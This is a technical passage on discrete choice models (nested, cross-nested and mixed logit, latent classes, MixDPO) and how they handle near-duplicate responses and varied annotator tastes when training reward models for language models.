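For nested logit, each response belongs to one nest $m$, which has a dissimilarity parameter $\lambda_m$ between 0 and 1. The generating function is

$$G=\sum_m\Big(\sum_{j\in m} y_j^{1/\lambda_m}\Big)^{\lambda_m}.$$

Differentiating gives a probability with two factors:

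$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i/\lambda_m}}{e^{I_m}}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda_m I_m}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda_k I_k}}, \qquad I_m=\ln\sum_{j\in m}e^{V_j/\lambda_m}.$$

The right-hand factor is the probability that the winner comes from nest $m$, and the left-hand factor is the probability that response $i$ wins given that the winner is in that nest. $I_m$ is the nest's inclusive value, and $\lambda_m I_m$ is, up to a constant, the expected utility of the best response in the nest. For example, a nest of $n$ responses, each with a reward of zero, competes with the other nests like a single response with a reward of $\lambda_m\ln n$. For three responses, this reward is 1.10 at $\lambda_m=1$ and 0.33 at $\lambda_m=0.3$.

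Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, explains that the model describes a single choice among all the responses, and cautions against reading the formula as a choice of nest followed by a choice of response within it. Hess interprets $\lambda$ through each response's noise, which is the sum of a part shared by its whole nest and a part of its own. $\lambda$ is the ratio of the scale of utility overall to the scale within the nest. The response's own part therefore makes up a fraction $\lambda^2$ of the noise variance, so two responses in the same nest have a correlation of $1-\lambda^2$.

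Suppose three responses are equally good and two of them, A and B, share a nest. The outsider, C, wins with probability $1/(1+2^\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Correlation of A and B | C wins | A wins, and B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 44.8% | 27.6% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 50% | 25% |

The multinomial probit gave almost the same answer for this case, with C winning 44.9% of the time at a correlation of 0.9.

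If $\lambda$ were above 1, the shared part of the noise would need a negative variance. The formula still produces probabilities, and estimates above 1 do occur. Such values can violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Suppose C beats A 90% of the time, and the developer adds B, which is as good as A and in the same nest. With $\lambda=2$, A's share rises from 10% to 15%. But if all three responses are equally good, A's share falls from 50% to 40%, which is compatible with utility maximisation. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, show that with a rich enough range of options, a $\lambda$ above 1 always violates regularity somewhere. Language models can write responses of almost any quality, so a developer should expect such violations. A negative $\lambda$ is worse, because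 improving a response could then make people less likely to choose it, as *Tractable Profit Maximization over Multiple Attributes under Discrete Choice Models* (2020) points out.

Some software fits a version of the model without the division by $\lambda$ inside the nest. Hess warns that this is a different model, not just a different normalisation. Adding a constant to every utility can change its predictions. For example, with $\lambda=0.5$, it gives C the correct 41% when all three rewards are 0, but 66% when they are all 2. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, so a reward model should not use this version.

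### What pairs reveal about a nest

When only one member of a nest is on offer, its $\lambda$ cancels out of the formula. The win probability for a pair is therefore

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_i-V_j}{\lambda}\right)\ \text{within a nest}, \qquad \sigma(V_i-V_j)\ \text{across nests}.$$

Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and responses B and C have rewards of 0, and that A and B share a nest with $\lambda=0.5$ while C is outside it. A then beats B 88% of the time but beats C only 73% of the time, even though B and C have equal rewards and each beats the other half the time. A and B share much of their noise, so the difference in reward decides more of the comparisons between them than between A and C.

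Pairwise data can therefore reveal $\lambda$ if the analyst knows the nests:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{log-odds of A over C}-\text{log-odds of B over C}}{\text{log-odds of A over B}}.$$

Here that is $(1-0)/2=0.5$. If A and B had equal rewards, the formula would give $0/0$. Every value of $\lambda$ would predict a 50% win rate between A and B, and their win rates against C would not depend on $\lambda$ either. A small difference in reward makes the estimate of $\lambda$ imprecise. With 400 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of $\lambda$ is about 0.08 in this example, but it would be about 0.30 if A's reward were 0.25.

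This doesn't contradict the proof that pairs cannot identify an unrestricted covariance matrix, because nested logit restricts the matrix. It assumes that all responses have the same variance, that every pair within a nest has the same correlation, and that responses in different nests are uncorrelated. Those assumptions could be wrong. For instance, annotators might compare similar responses more accurately because the differences are easier to spot, which could produce exactly the same pairwise win rates without any correlation in tastes. A few best-of-three choices would help distinguish these explanations. Nested logit predicts that A, B and C would win 65%, 9% and 26% of those choices, while a logit model with the same rewards predicts 58%, 21% and 21%.

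Ignoring the nest also distorts the rewards. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry gives C a reward about 0.23 higher than B's, because B loses consistently to the similar but better A. A developer who trusts the nest assignments but doesn't want to estimate $\lambda$ could fit Bradley–Terry using only comparisons across nests, since these follow the ordinary logistic curve. This works only if there are enough cross-nest comparisons to link all the responses.

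### How larger choice sets misled a reward model

Xu and colleagues showed early on how near-copies can affect RLHF. They simulated a population in which 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. There were 10 possible messages of the popular kind and 100 of the other. They generated the choice sets with their starting language model, which wrote the popular kind 80% of the time.

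The policy almost always wrote the popular kind of message when trained on enough pairwise comparisons, but almost always wrote the unpopular kind when trained on larger choice sets. Direct preference optimization failed in the same way as training with a separate reward model.

If the two kinds had equal rewards, a logit model would predict that the popular kind wins in proportion to its share of each choice set. Training gives it the higher reward only if people choose it more often than that. In sets of $k$ messages that contain both kinds, the average share of the popular kind is

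$$F=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the probability that the starting model writes it. For pairs, $F$ is 50% whatever the value of $\zeta$, because a mixed pair always contains one message of each kind. Any majority is then enough, and this is why pairwise training hid the flaw. With $\zeta=0.8$, $F$ rises to 60% for sets of three and 66% for sets of four, so a 60% majority is no longer enough. A starting model that already favours popular messages makes the problem worse, because it fills the choice sets with messages that compete for the same people.

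The policy switches completely to unpopular messages partly because of how Xu and colleagues set up the training. Their objective weights the reward more heavily relative to the KL penalty as the dataset grows, so even a small advantage in reward eventually determines what the policy writes. With a fixed penalty, the policy would shift only partly towards unpopular messages.

Their experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a single question, about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs chose the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. One trained on 800 sets, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, did worse than guessing.

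Nested logit could correct this by putting the three GPT-4 answers in a nest. If they are equally good and together win 70% of the time, the reward advantage of the informative style is $\ln(7/3)-\lambda\ln 3$, or $0.85-1.10\lambda$. This is −0.25 in the logit model, where $\lambda=1$, but it has the right sign for any $\lambda$ below 0.77. The developer can't estimate $\lambda$ from sets with this one format alone, because either a higher reward or a higher $\lambda$ could explain why GPT-4's answers won more often. Estimating it would also require some pairs, or sets with a different mix of styles.

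Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each larger choice into pairs might be more robust. But splitting would still favour the response unlike the others, as in the earlier three-way example. The concise style would win 56% of the comparisons between styles, because each of its wins creates three such pairs and each of its losses creates only one.

They also found that two methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even with ordinary pairs. Both train the policy so that its probabilities for two messages match the annotators' choices between them. If 60% of people prefer one idea, each wording of it should be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. With ten wordings of each idea, the policy expresses the popular one 60% of the time. But if the unpopular idea has 100 wordings instead, the popular one appears only 13% of the time under inclusive learning.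 Longer answers usually have more wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour length.

They left the design of better algorithms to others. The correlated probit of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues is one response to the problem. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models directly on choices from larger sets, but its multinomial logit version keeps IIA and so could make the same mistake. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) applies nested logit and other GEV models to gradient bandits, algorithms that learn by trial and error which action gives the highest reward. No one seems to have published a nested logit or other GEV reward model for language models.

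### Choosing the nests

A nest should contain responses that the same people tend to like for reasons the reward doesn't already include. If everyone prefers shorter answers, the reward can account for length, so a nest isn't needed. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, someone who unexpectedly likes one long answer will probably like another, so it makes sense to group answers by length.

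The easiest label to collect is how the developer produced each response, such as which model wrote it or which system prompt it followed. This would have worked for Xu and colleagues, whose two models wrote in different styles. It would work less well for a political question, where annotators care mostly about the conclusion and two models may reach the same one. Nests based on stance would suit that question better, but a person or model has to label the stance of each response. Clustering embeddings requires no labels, but like a kernel based on textual similarity, it can treat responses as similar when they share wording but differ in stance.

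Choices can also show which responses belong together. In nested logit, the odds between two responses in the same nest don't depend on which other responses are offered. Kovach and Tserenjigmid use this property to define similarity and recover the nests. With three responses, nested logit requires at least one pair to have the same odds in the three-way choice as in a two-way choice. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the odds of A over B are 7.4 to 1 in both cases. The odds of B against C fall from even to about 1 to 3 when A is added, so B and C belong in different nests.

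Odds in real data never match exactly, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid choose the grouping that comes closest to satisfying these conditions. Ten responses can be grouped in 115,975 ways, but the method's similarity measure narrows the search to at most as many candidate nests as there are responses. The method still requires many choices from different subsets of the same responses. A developer could collect these choices for a few prompts, find out whether style, stance or length best predicts the nests, and then use that feature to group responses in the rest of the data.

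Putting responses in the wrong nests can produce a $\lambda$ above 1. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and A and B are near-copies with $\lambda=0.3$, but the developer nests A with C. B wins 27.6% of the three-way choices, less than the one third that logit predicts. In the developer's model, B is alone in its nest, so a $\lambda$ below 1 would give it more than a third. If pairwise data fix the three rewards as equal, the estimate of $\lambda$ is 1.39. A developer who gets a value above 1 should therefore check both the nests and context effects such as attraction, which can also raise the share of an existing response.

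Some responses are similar at more than one level. Answers to a policy question might divide by stance, and the answers that share a stance might divide into groups of paraphrases. Nested logit allows smaller nests inside larger ones, but software may report each nest's parameter relative to either the level directly above or the top of the tree. Suppose the stance nest has a value of 0.5 and the paraphrase nest inside it has a value of 0.8. The model is valid under the first convention but not under the second, because paraphrases would then be less similar to one another than answers that merely share a stance. Hess notes that the difference disappears in models with only one level of nests, so it is easy to miss.

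### Overlapping nests

A short, sceptical answer resembles other short answers in one way and other sceptical answers in another. Cross-nested logit lets it belong partly to both nests. Each response $j$ gets a weight $\alpha_{jm}$ for each nest $m$, and the generating function becomes

$$G=\sum_m\Big(\sum_j(\alpha_{jm}\,y_j)^{1/\lambda_m}\Big)^{\lambda_m}, \qquad \sum_m\alpha_{jm}=1.$$

When $\lambda$ varies between nests, as it does here, researchers often call the model generalized nested logit. It satisfies the conditions of McFadden's theorem if no weight is negative and $0 < \lambda_m \leq 1$ for every nest $m$. *A variational autoencoder approach for choice set generation and implicit perception* (2021) gives equivalent conditions.

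Overlapping nests make cross-nested logit very flexible. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the analyst can choose any nests, weights and positive $\lambda$, it can fit any choice probabilities, including ones that no random utility model can produce. A good fit is then no evidence that the nests are right. Developers who use the model should fix the nests in advance from known features of the responses, keep $\lambda$ at or below 1, and check its predictions on sets they didn't use for fitting.

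Paired combinatorial logit creates a nest for every pair of options, so nobody has to choose the nests. Ten responses would have 45 nests, each with its own $\lambda$. In the version in *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019), each response divides its weight equally among its nests. This limits how similar the model can treat two responses as being, which makes it a poor choice for paraphrases. Suppose three responses are equally good, A and B are exact copies, and C is unrelated. Half of A's weight is in the nest it shares with B and half in the one it shares with C. Even with $\lambda$ close to zero for the nest of A and B, C wins only 40% of the time, when it should win 50%. The limit becomes tighter with more responses because each pair gets a smaller part of the weight.

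Generating functions also exist outside the GEV family. *Choice Probability Generating Functions* (Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire, 2012) shows that every random utility model with additive noise, including the multinomial probit, has a function whose gradient gives its choice probabilities. But this function may not have a simple formula, so computing the probabilities can still require simulation.

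### Cheaper corrections for near-copies

Besides the structured probit, transport planners have other ways to handle routes that share roads. One is to treat each road as a nest. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) develops several models that account for shared roads and are special cases of cross-nested logit. A cheaper method is to keep the softmax and add a path-size term, which reduces the weight of routes that overlap:

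$$P(i)\propto e^{V_i}\sum_{l\in i}\frac{L_l}{L_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N_l}.$$

Here $L_l$ is the length of road $l$, $L_i$ is the length of the whole route, and $N_l$ is the number of available routes that use that road. The path-size term is 1 for a route that shares no roads, 0.75 for a route that shares half its length with one other route, and 0.5 for each of two identical routes.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, developed a similar correction for robots that learn from people's movements. Their model, LESS, divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how many other paths have similar features:

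$$P(i)\propto\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j s(i,j)}.$$

The similarity $s(i,j)$ is highest when two paths have the same features and falls as their features become more different. The sum includes the path itself, so three paths with identical features each get a third of the weight that each would have alone.

One experiment compared the softmax with LESS by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. A second group had the same choice with two more paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. The softmax predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. A nested logit with the right-hand paths in one nest would match the observed share with $\lambda\approx0.24$, so people treated those paths as nearly identical. The second group had only 37 people, so this estimate is imprecise.

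LESS also helped robots learn more consistently from a single demonstration in two of three household tasks. But when Bobu and colleagues combined demonstrations from 12 people, the ordinary softmax was more consistent. Reward models for language also pool many people's choices, so LESS's advantage may not carry over to them.

Both corrections count similar options without considering how good they are. Suppose A and B are unrelated and equally popular, and the developer adds a copy of B with a fatal error that nobody would choose. If the similarity measure doesn't detect the error, either correction halves B's weight, and A's share rises from 50% to 67%, which violates regularity. Nested logit avoids this because a response with a very low reward adds almost nothing to the inclusive value of its nest.

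LESS also reduces to Bradley–Terry on pairwise data if it calculates similarity only among the responses being compared. The two responses in a pair are equally similar to each other, so the correction cancels.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that, with pairwise data from annotators who have different tastes, adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the rewards from standard RLHF, even if the dataset records every pair's true win rate. In the earlier example where A beat both its rivals but B had the higher average win rate, adding two copies of C raises B's average from 62.5% to 71% and A's from 57.5% to 59%. The gap between their rewards therefore widens, even though A and B are unchanged.

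Their solution gives each response a weight $w$ and multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses:

$$-\sum_{x,x'} w(x)\,w(x')\,p(x\text{ beats }x')\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big).$$

They also penalize large rewards. To calculate the weights, they represent each response as a point in a feature space and assign every other point in that space to the nearest response. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it. In one example, three responses sit at three corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside that response raises the combined weight of the two to only 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if responses with similar features have similar rewards for every annotator.

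If the three copies of C shared the weight of one response, the averages for A and B would return to 57.5% and 62.5%, and B would still rank above A. Sharing the weight stops copies from changing the result, but the result still depends on which distinct responses are in the dataset.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the average rewards under the weighted method. The experiment used one prompt and simulated preferences, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

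The weights also depend on the feature space. A garbled response could receive a large weight because it is far from all the others. The proof assumes many comparisons for every pair, but most responses in a preference dataset appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses by features and then treating each group as a single option, which brings back the problem of choosing nests.

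*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* does not use a reward, so it needs neither weights nor nests. It trains towards a maximal lottery, the policy with the best worst-case win rate, which Zhang and colleagues also aim for. In its simulation, the trained policy produced option B almost every time, with or without the third option that had reversed the choice under RLHF.

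## Letting annotators differ: mixed logit and latent classes

Nested logit requires the developer to decide which responses are alike. Mixed logit instead assumes that each annotator follows an ordinary logit model with their own tastes, and the developer estimates how those tastes vary from person to person. Two responses then compete closely if the same people like both.

### One set of tastes per annotator

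Write annotator $n$'s reward for a response as $\theta_n^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the prompt and response and $\theta_n$ contains that person's weights. Someone with weights $\theta$ chooses response $i$ with the usual softmax probability:

$$L_i(\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta^\top\phi_j}}.$$

The analyst doesn't know anyone's weights, so the model averages this probability over the mixing distribution $f$, which describes how the weights vary across annotators:

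$$P(i)=\int L_i(\theta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The mixing distribution can be continuous, like a normal distribution, or discrete, with a few types of people. In the discrete case, the integral becomes a weighted sum over the types, and the model is a latent class model.

Suppose A and B are long answers and C is a short one. Half the annotators give each long answer a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 0. The other half give each long answer a reward of 0 and the short one a reward of 2.

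| Annotators | A beats C as a pair | A wins from all three | B wins from all three | C wins from all three | Odds of A to C, pair | Odds of A to C, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long | 88.1% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Prefer short | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 1 to 7.4 | 1 to 7.4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 42.5% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

Each group keeps the same odds of A against C when B is added, so each satisfies IIA, but the population as a whole does not. About three quarters of B's share comes from people who would otherwise have chosen A.

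When the same annotator makes several choices, one draw of tastes governs all of them. The probability of the choices $i_1,\dots,i_T$ is

$$P(i_1,\dots,i_T)=\int \prod_{t=1}^{T} L_{i_t}(\theta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The product is inside the integral because an annotator's weights stay the same across choices. In the example, an annotator who twice compares a long answer with a short one has a 79% chance of preferring the same length both times. If the model redrew the weights for each comparison, it would predict 50%.

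### A theorem about approximation

Mixed logit owes much of its popularity to a theorem by McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*. They assume the following:

- The observed features of the options and the choosers lie in closed, bounded sets.
- Choice sets have a maximum size, and the options in a set always differ in their observed features.
- Utility is a bounded, continuous function of the observed features and the unobserved influences on choice, and the distribution of those influences changes continuously with the features.
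- Ties have zero probability.

Then, for any tolerance, some mixed logit model matches the true choice probabilities to within that tolerance in every choice set. The proof approximates the utility function by a polynomial in the observed features, with coefficients that vary randomly across people. It then adds a little Gumbel noise so that each person's choices follow a logit model.

The example shows why the noise must be small. If A and B were near-copies, C should win half of the three-way choices, but it wins only 42.5% because A and B have independent Gumbel noise. Changing the rewards from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 makes the noise smaller relative to the rewards and raises C's share to 48.7%.

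The theorem doesn't specify which polynomial terms or mixing distribution to use. Train (2008), in *EM Algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, calls it only an existence proof. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) proves that, for a fixed list of $n$ options, a mixed logit that is linear in $K$ features can approximate every random utility model across choice sets only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. In practice, this condition is nearly always equivalent to $K \ge n-1$.

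For example, suppose three responses contain no jokes, one joke and two jokes. The model gives each person a weight on the number of jokes and each response a constant that is the same for everyone. The reward of the one-joke response, minus the average of the other two rewards, is then the same for every annotator. Based on rewards alone, nobody ranks the one-joke response last if this difference is positive, and nobody ranks it first if the difference is negative. The model therefore can't represent a population in which some people rank it first and others rank it last, except through Gumbel noise. Adding the square of the number of jokes as a second feature removes this restriction.

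*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* applies the result to sales of four DVDs with two recorded features. Linear mixed logit could not closely approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. No mixing distribution lets many buyers switch between the first and third DVDs, so a retailer using the model could misjudge which DVD to drop.

Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, therefore use separate names for the two models. They reserve "mixed logit" for mixtures over unrestricted utility functions, and call the version with linear utilities "random coefficients logit". They also give a reason to like the linear version. It is the only model that satisfies three conditions:

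- An option that is at least as good on every feature is at least as likely to win.
- Small changes in the features cause small changes in the probabilities.
- The prediction for one decision stays the same if the analyst models it together with an unrelated one.

The third condition suits annotation work, where one person judges many unrelated prompts.

Even with enough features, the data may not determine which mixed logit is right. As with the multinomial probit, differences in taste can be undetectable in pairs from unidentified annotators. In the example with long and short answers, every pair splits 50–50, so a model with no variation in tastes would fit the pairs perfectly but predict that C wins 33% of three-way choices instead of 42.5%.

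McFadden and Train also warn that the estimates can grow without limit if people's utilities are linear in the chosen features and contain no further noise, because the fit then keeps improving as the weights get larger. They consider this rare in practice, since any real model leaves something out.

### Which tastes vary, and with what distribution

A developer first has to choose the features whose weights can differ between annotators. Letting every weight on a large embedding vary would bring back the multinomial probit's problem of too many covariances. A more practical model would keep one shared neural reward and add a few varying weights:

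$$r_n(x,y)=r(x,y)+\theta_n^\top z(x,y).$$

Here $z$ might contain length, amount of hedging and use of humour. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which a few factors or classes were enough to capture quite complex differences in taste.

The next choice is the mixing distribution. A normal distribution gives some annotators positive weights and others negative weights. This is reasonable for length, which some annotators like and others dislike. It is less plausible for accuracy. If the weight on accuracy had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model would imply that 16% of annotators prefer inaccurate answers.

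A lognormal distribution keeps every weight positive but has a long right tail. Suppose the median weight is 1 and the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean weight is then 3.1, and 1% of annotators have weights above 32. Choices contain little information about this tail. When two responses differ by one unit of the feature, an annotator with a weight of 10 already chooses the better one 99.995% of the time, so a weight of 30 would look almost the same in the data. But the tail has a large effect on the average reward, which a developer might use to train a policy.

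Transport planners have seen both problems. In *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using Mixed Logit models*, Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005) simulated 4,306 choices between air, car and rail using known tastes. Some travellers were indifferent to travel time, and the rest disliked it. The table shows what each fitted model implied about the value of saving an hour, in Canadian dollars.

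| Distribution of the weight on time | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tastes | – | 70 | 56 | 0 to 192 |
| Same for everyone | −3171 | 14 | – | – |
| Normal | −3008 | 109 | 94 | −76 to 293 |
| Lognormal | −3031 | 120 | 200 | 7 to 590 |
| Bounded ($S_B$) | −3010 | 101 | 69 | 1 to 187 |

The normal model fit best, but it implied that 12.4% of travellers liked longer journeys when none did. The lognormal model's estimate of the standard deviation was more than three times too large. The $S_B$ distribution, a flexible shape with limits on both sides, came closest to the true spread. All three overestimated the mean, but ignoring the differences between travellers gave a much worse estimate.

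Forcing a weight to have the expected sign can hide problems. If some annotators misread the instructions and chose the worse response, a negative weight would be evidence of the mistake. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend distributions whose limits the analyst estimates from the data.

Dividing by a lognormal weight can produce enormous ratios, because the weight can be close to zero. Economists divide the weight on a feature by the weight on price to estimate how much people would pay for it. A reward modeller might similarly use the weight on length to estimate how many extra words an annotator would accept for one more correct fact. If the model implies that some people hardly care about length, their ratios will be enormous and will dominate the average. Crastes dit Sourd (2023), in *A new empirical approach for mitigating exploding implicit prices*, moves the distribution away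 from zero by adding a constant equal to its original median. On five datasets, the shifted version fit as well as the ordinary lognormal and gave substantially lower average willingness to pay.

### Scale differences that look like taste differences

In the earlier example, specialists had weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, while crowd workers had 1 and 0.5, a difference that noise alone could explain. If the analyst lets the two weights vary independently, the fitted population will also contain two kinds of people who don't exist in the example, those with weights of 2 and 0.5, who value accuracy four times as much as brevity, and those with weights of 1 and 1, who value the two equally. Hess and Rose warn in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that uncorrelated weights are likely to overstate differences in taste in this way.

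Letting the weights be correlated corrects the predictions, because a difference in scale multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor. But all the weights have to vary from person to person, since holding even one fixed rules out differences in overall scale.

The correlations still don't show where the variation came from. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) uses the example of energy-efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, while buyers who dislike borrowing may want only the rebate. Differences in scale add a positive correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 combines all three effects, and choices alone cannot separate them. Hess and Rose think an analyst should be able to separate them with another measurement related to scale.

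The opposite mistake is to let only the scale vary. Hess and Train show that the scale parameter then absorbs differences in taste as far as it can, so a better fit than ordinary logit doesn't show that the variation is in scale.

### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought a model with random scale to language-model training in January 2026. Ordinary DPO uses the gap

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

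and minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ with a fixed $\beta$, here 0.1. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as a random preference strength and minimises

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

In the lognormal version, training averages over 16 random values of $\beta$ at each update. In the Gamma version, the average equals an infinite series, which the code cuts off after 1,000 terms. Both versions start with a mean $\beta$ of about 0.12 and learn the distribution's two parameters together with the policy. The lognormal version took about 2% longer to train than DPO, and the Gamma version took about 10% longer.

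The experiments used two small open-weight models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and includes prompts about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators from several cultures, though the experiments used only its English part. Anthropic HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, has about 115 annotators. For 425 test prompts per dataset, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answer with an answer from the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

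| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal MixDPO | Gamma MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Five of the 12 differences from DPO were statistically significant. Three were gains for Pythia, from both versions on PRISM and the Gamma version on Community Alignment. The other two were losses for the Gamma version on Anthropic HH.

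The paper's appendix gives different win rates for the same settings. With Pythia on PRISM, DPO scores 58.7% instead of 51.1%. The Gamma version scores 64.0%, so its gain over DPO falls from 11.2 points to 5.3. The lognormal version's gain with Pythia on Anthropic HH becomes a loss, from 69.6% to 65.3%. The Gamma version's losses on that dataset remain.

The appendix also reports results for versions that draw $\beta$ from the starting distribution and never update it. With Pythia on PRISM, the fixed lognormal distribution scored 63.5% and the learned one 61.0%, so learning the distribution doesn't explain that gain. With Pythia on Anthropic HH, the fixed Gamma distribution scored only 47.3%, which suggests that the shape of the Gamma distribution caused the loss.

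The shape matters because of how MixDPO uses the random strength. It draws a new strength for every comparison, so the probability that the preferred response wins is

$$\Psi(\Delta)=\int \sigma(\beta\Delta)\,p(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

After the integration, $\Psi$ depends only on the gap $\Delta$. It equals 1/2 at a gap of zero, increases with the gap, and satisfies $\Psi(-\Delta)=1-\Psi(\Delta)$. It is therefore a link function, and it is the same for every annotator and comparison. MixDPO keeps one reward per response and replaces the logistic curve with one whose shape it learns, so it can't produce a cycle of preferences or any other violation of strong stochastic transitivity.

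Suppose the strength $\beta$ is 0.5 in half of all comparisons and 2 in the other half. The better response then wins 75.2% of the time at a reward gap of 1 and 85.7% at a gap of 2. The same win rates could arise because half of the annotators are careful and half careless, because every annotator's attention wanders, or because all annotators are equally consistent but their noise isn't Gumbel. The fitted spread of $\beta$ therefore need not measure differences between people.

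A panel version would keep each annotator's strength the same across comparisons. For two comparisons, each with a gap of 1, it would predict a 58.2% chance that an annotator picks the better response both times, compared with 56.5% if the strength is redrawn for each comparison. Detecting such a small difference would take many annotators, even with panel data.

Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. In the Gamma version, this variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and more slowly on the other two datasets. But the variance depends on the units of the gap. If the policy can take any form, halving every $\beta$ and doubling every gap cuts the variance by three quarters without changing the win probabilities. The spread relative to the mean would be a better measure, but it would still describe only the shape of the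 link function.

The new link also changes how far training moves the policy. To predict a 95% win rate, DPO needs a gap of 29, while at their starting values the lognormal version needs about 38 and the Gamma version about 49. This might partly explain why, on PRISM with Pythia, both versions increased the average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses across groups defined by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. The new link would tend to widen these gaps anyway, so the increase doesn't show that the policy serves each group better.

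Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes how strongly annotators respond to a shared idea of quality but leaves out disagreement about what quality is. The lognormal version may still be a useful alternative loss, although MixDPO did not beat DPO in the earlier test by Khorasani and colleagues.

### Latent classes

A latent class model can represent people who disagree about which response is better. Each class $c$ has its own weights $\theta_c$ and makes up a share $s_c$ of annotators. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which class but can work out the probabilities from each person's choices:

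$$h_{nc}=\frac{s_c\,\prod_t L_{i_t}(\theta_c)}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}\,\prod_t L_{i_t}(\theta_{c'})}.$$

In the example with long and short answers, someone who chooses the long answer in all three comparisons has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the class that prefers long answers. For someone who chooses it in two of the three, the probability is 88%.

Train estimates such models with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The analyst starts with a guess at the classes and repeats three steps until the estimates settle:

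1. Calculate each annotator's class probabilities.
2. Set each class's share to its average probability across annotators.
3. Refit an ordinary logit model for each class, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that they belong to it.

A model with 20 classes took less than 30 minutes to fit in standard statistical software, using seven features and nearly 10,000 choices between vehicles. A reward modeller could replace the logit in step 3 with a separate output layer for each class on top of a shared network.

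A latent class model doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, so it avoids the tails of the normal and lognormal distributions. But it treats everyone in a class as having identical tastes. If annotators' tastes vary smoothly, the classes are points that approximate a continuous distribution, and a developer shouldn't interpret them as natural groups of people.

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues applied the same idea to language models' own preferences. Their mixture has up to five components, each with its own score for every item. On each comparison, the model draws a component and follows its scores, but some fraction of the time it picks at random instead. As in MixDPO, the draws are independent across comparisons. But the components can rank the items differently, so the mixture can produce cycles, which MixDPO cannot.

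To test the mixture, they repeatedly hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture improved on a single Bradley–Terry model most for the driverless-car dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations.

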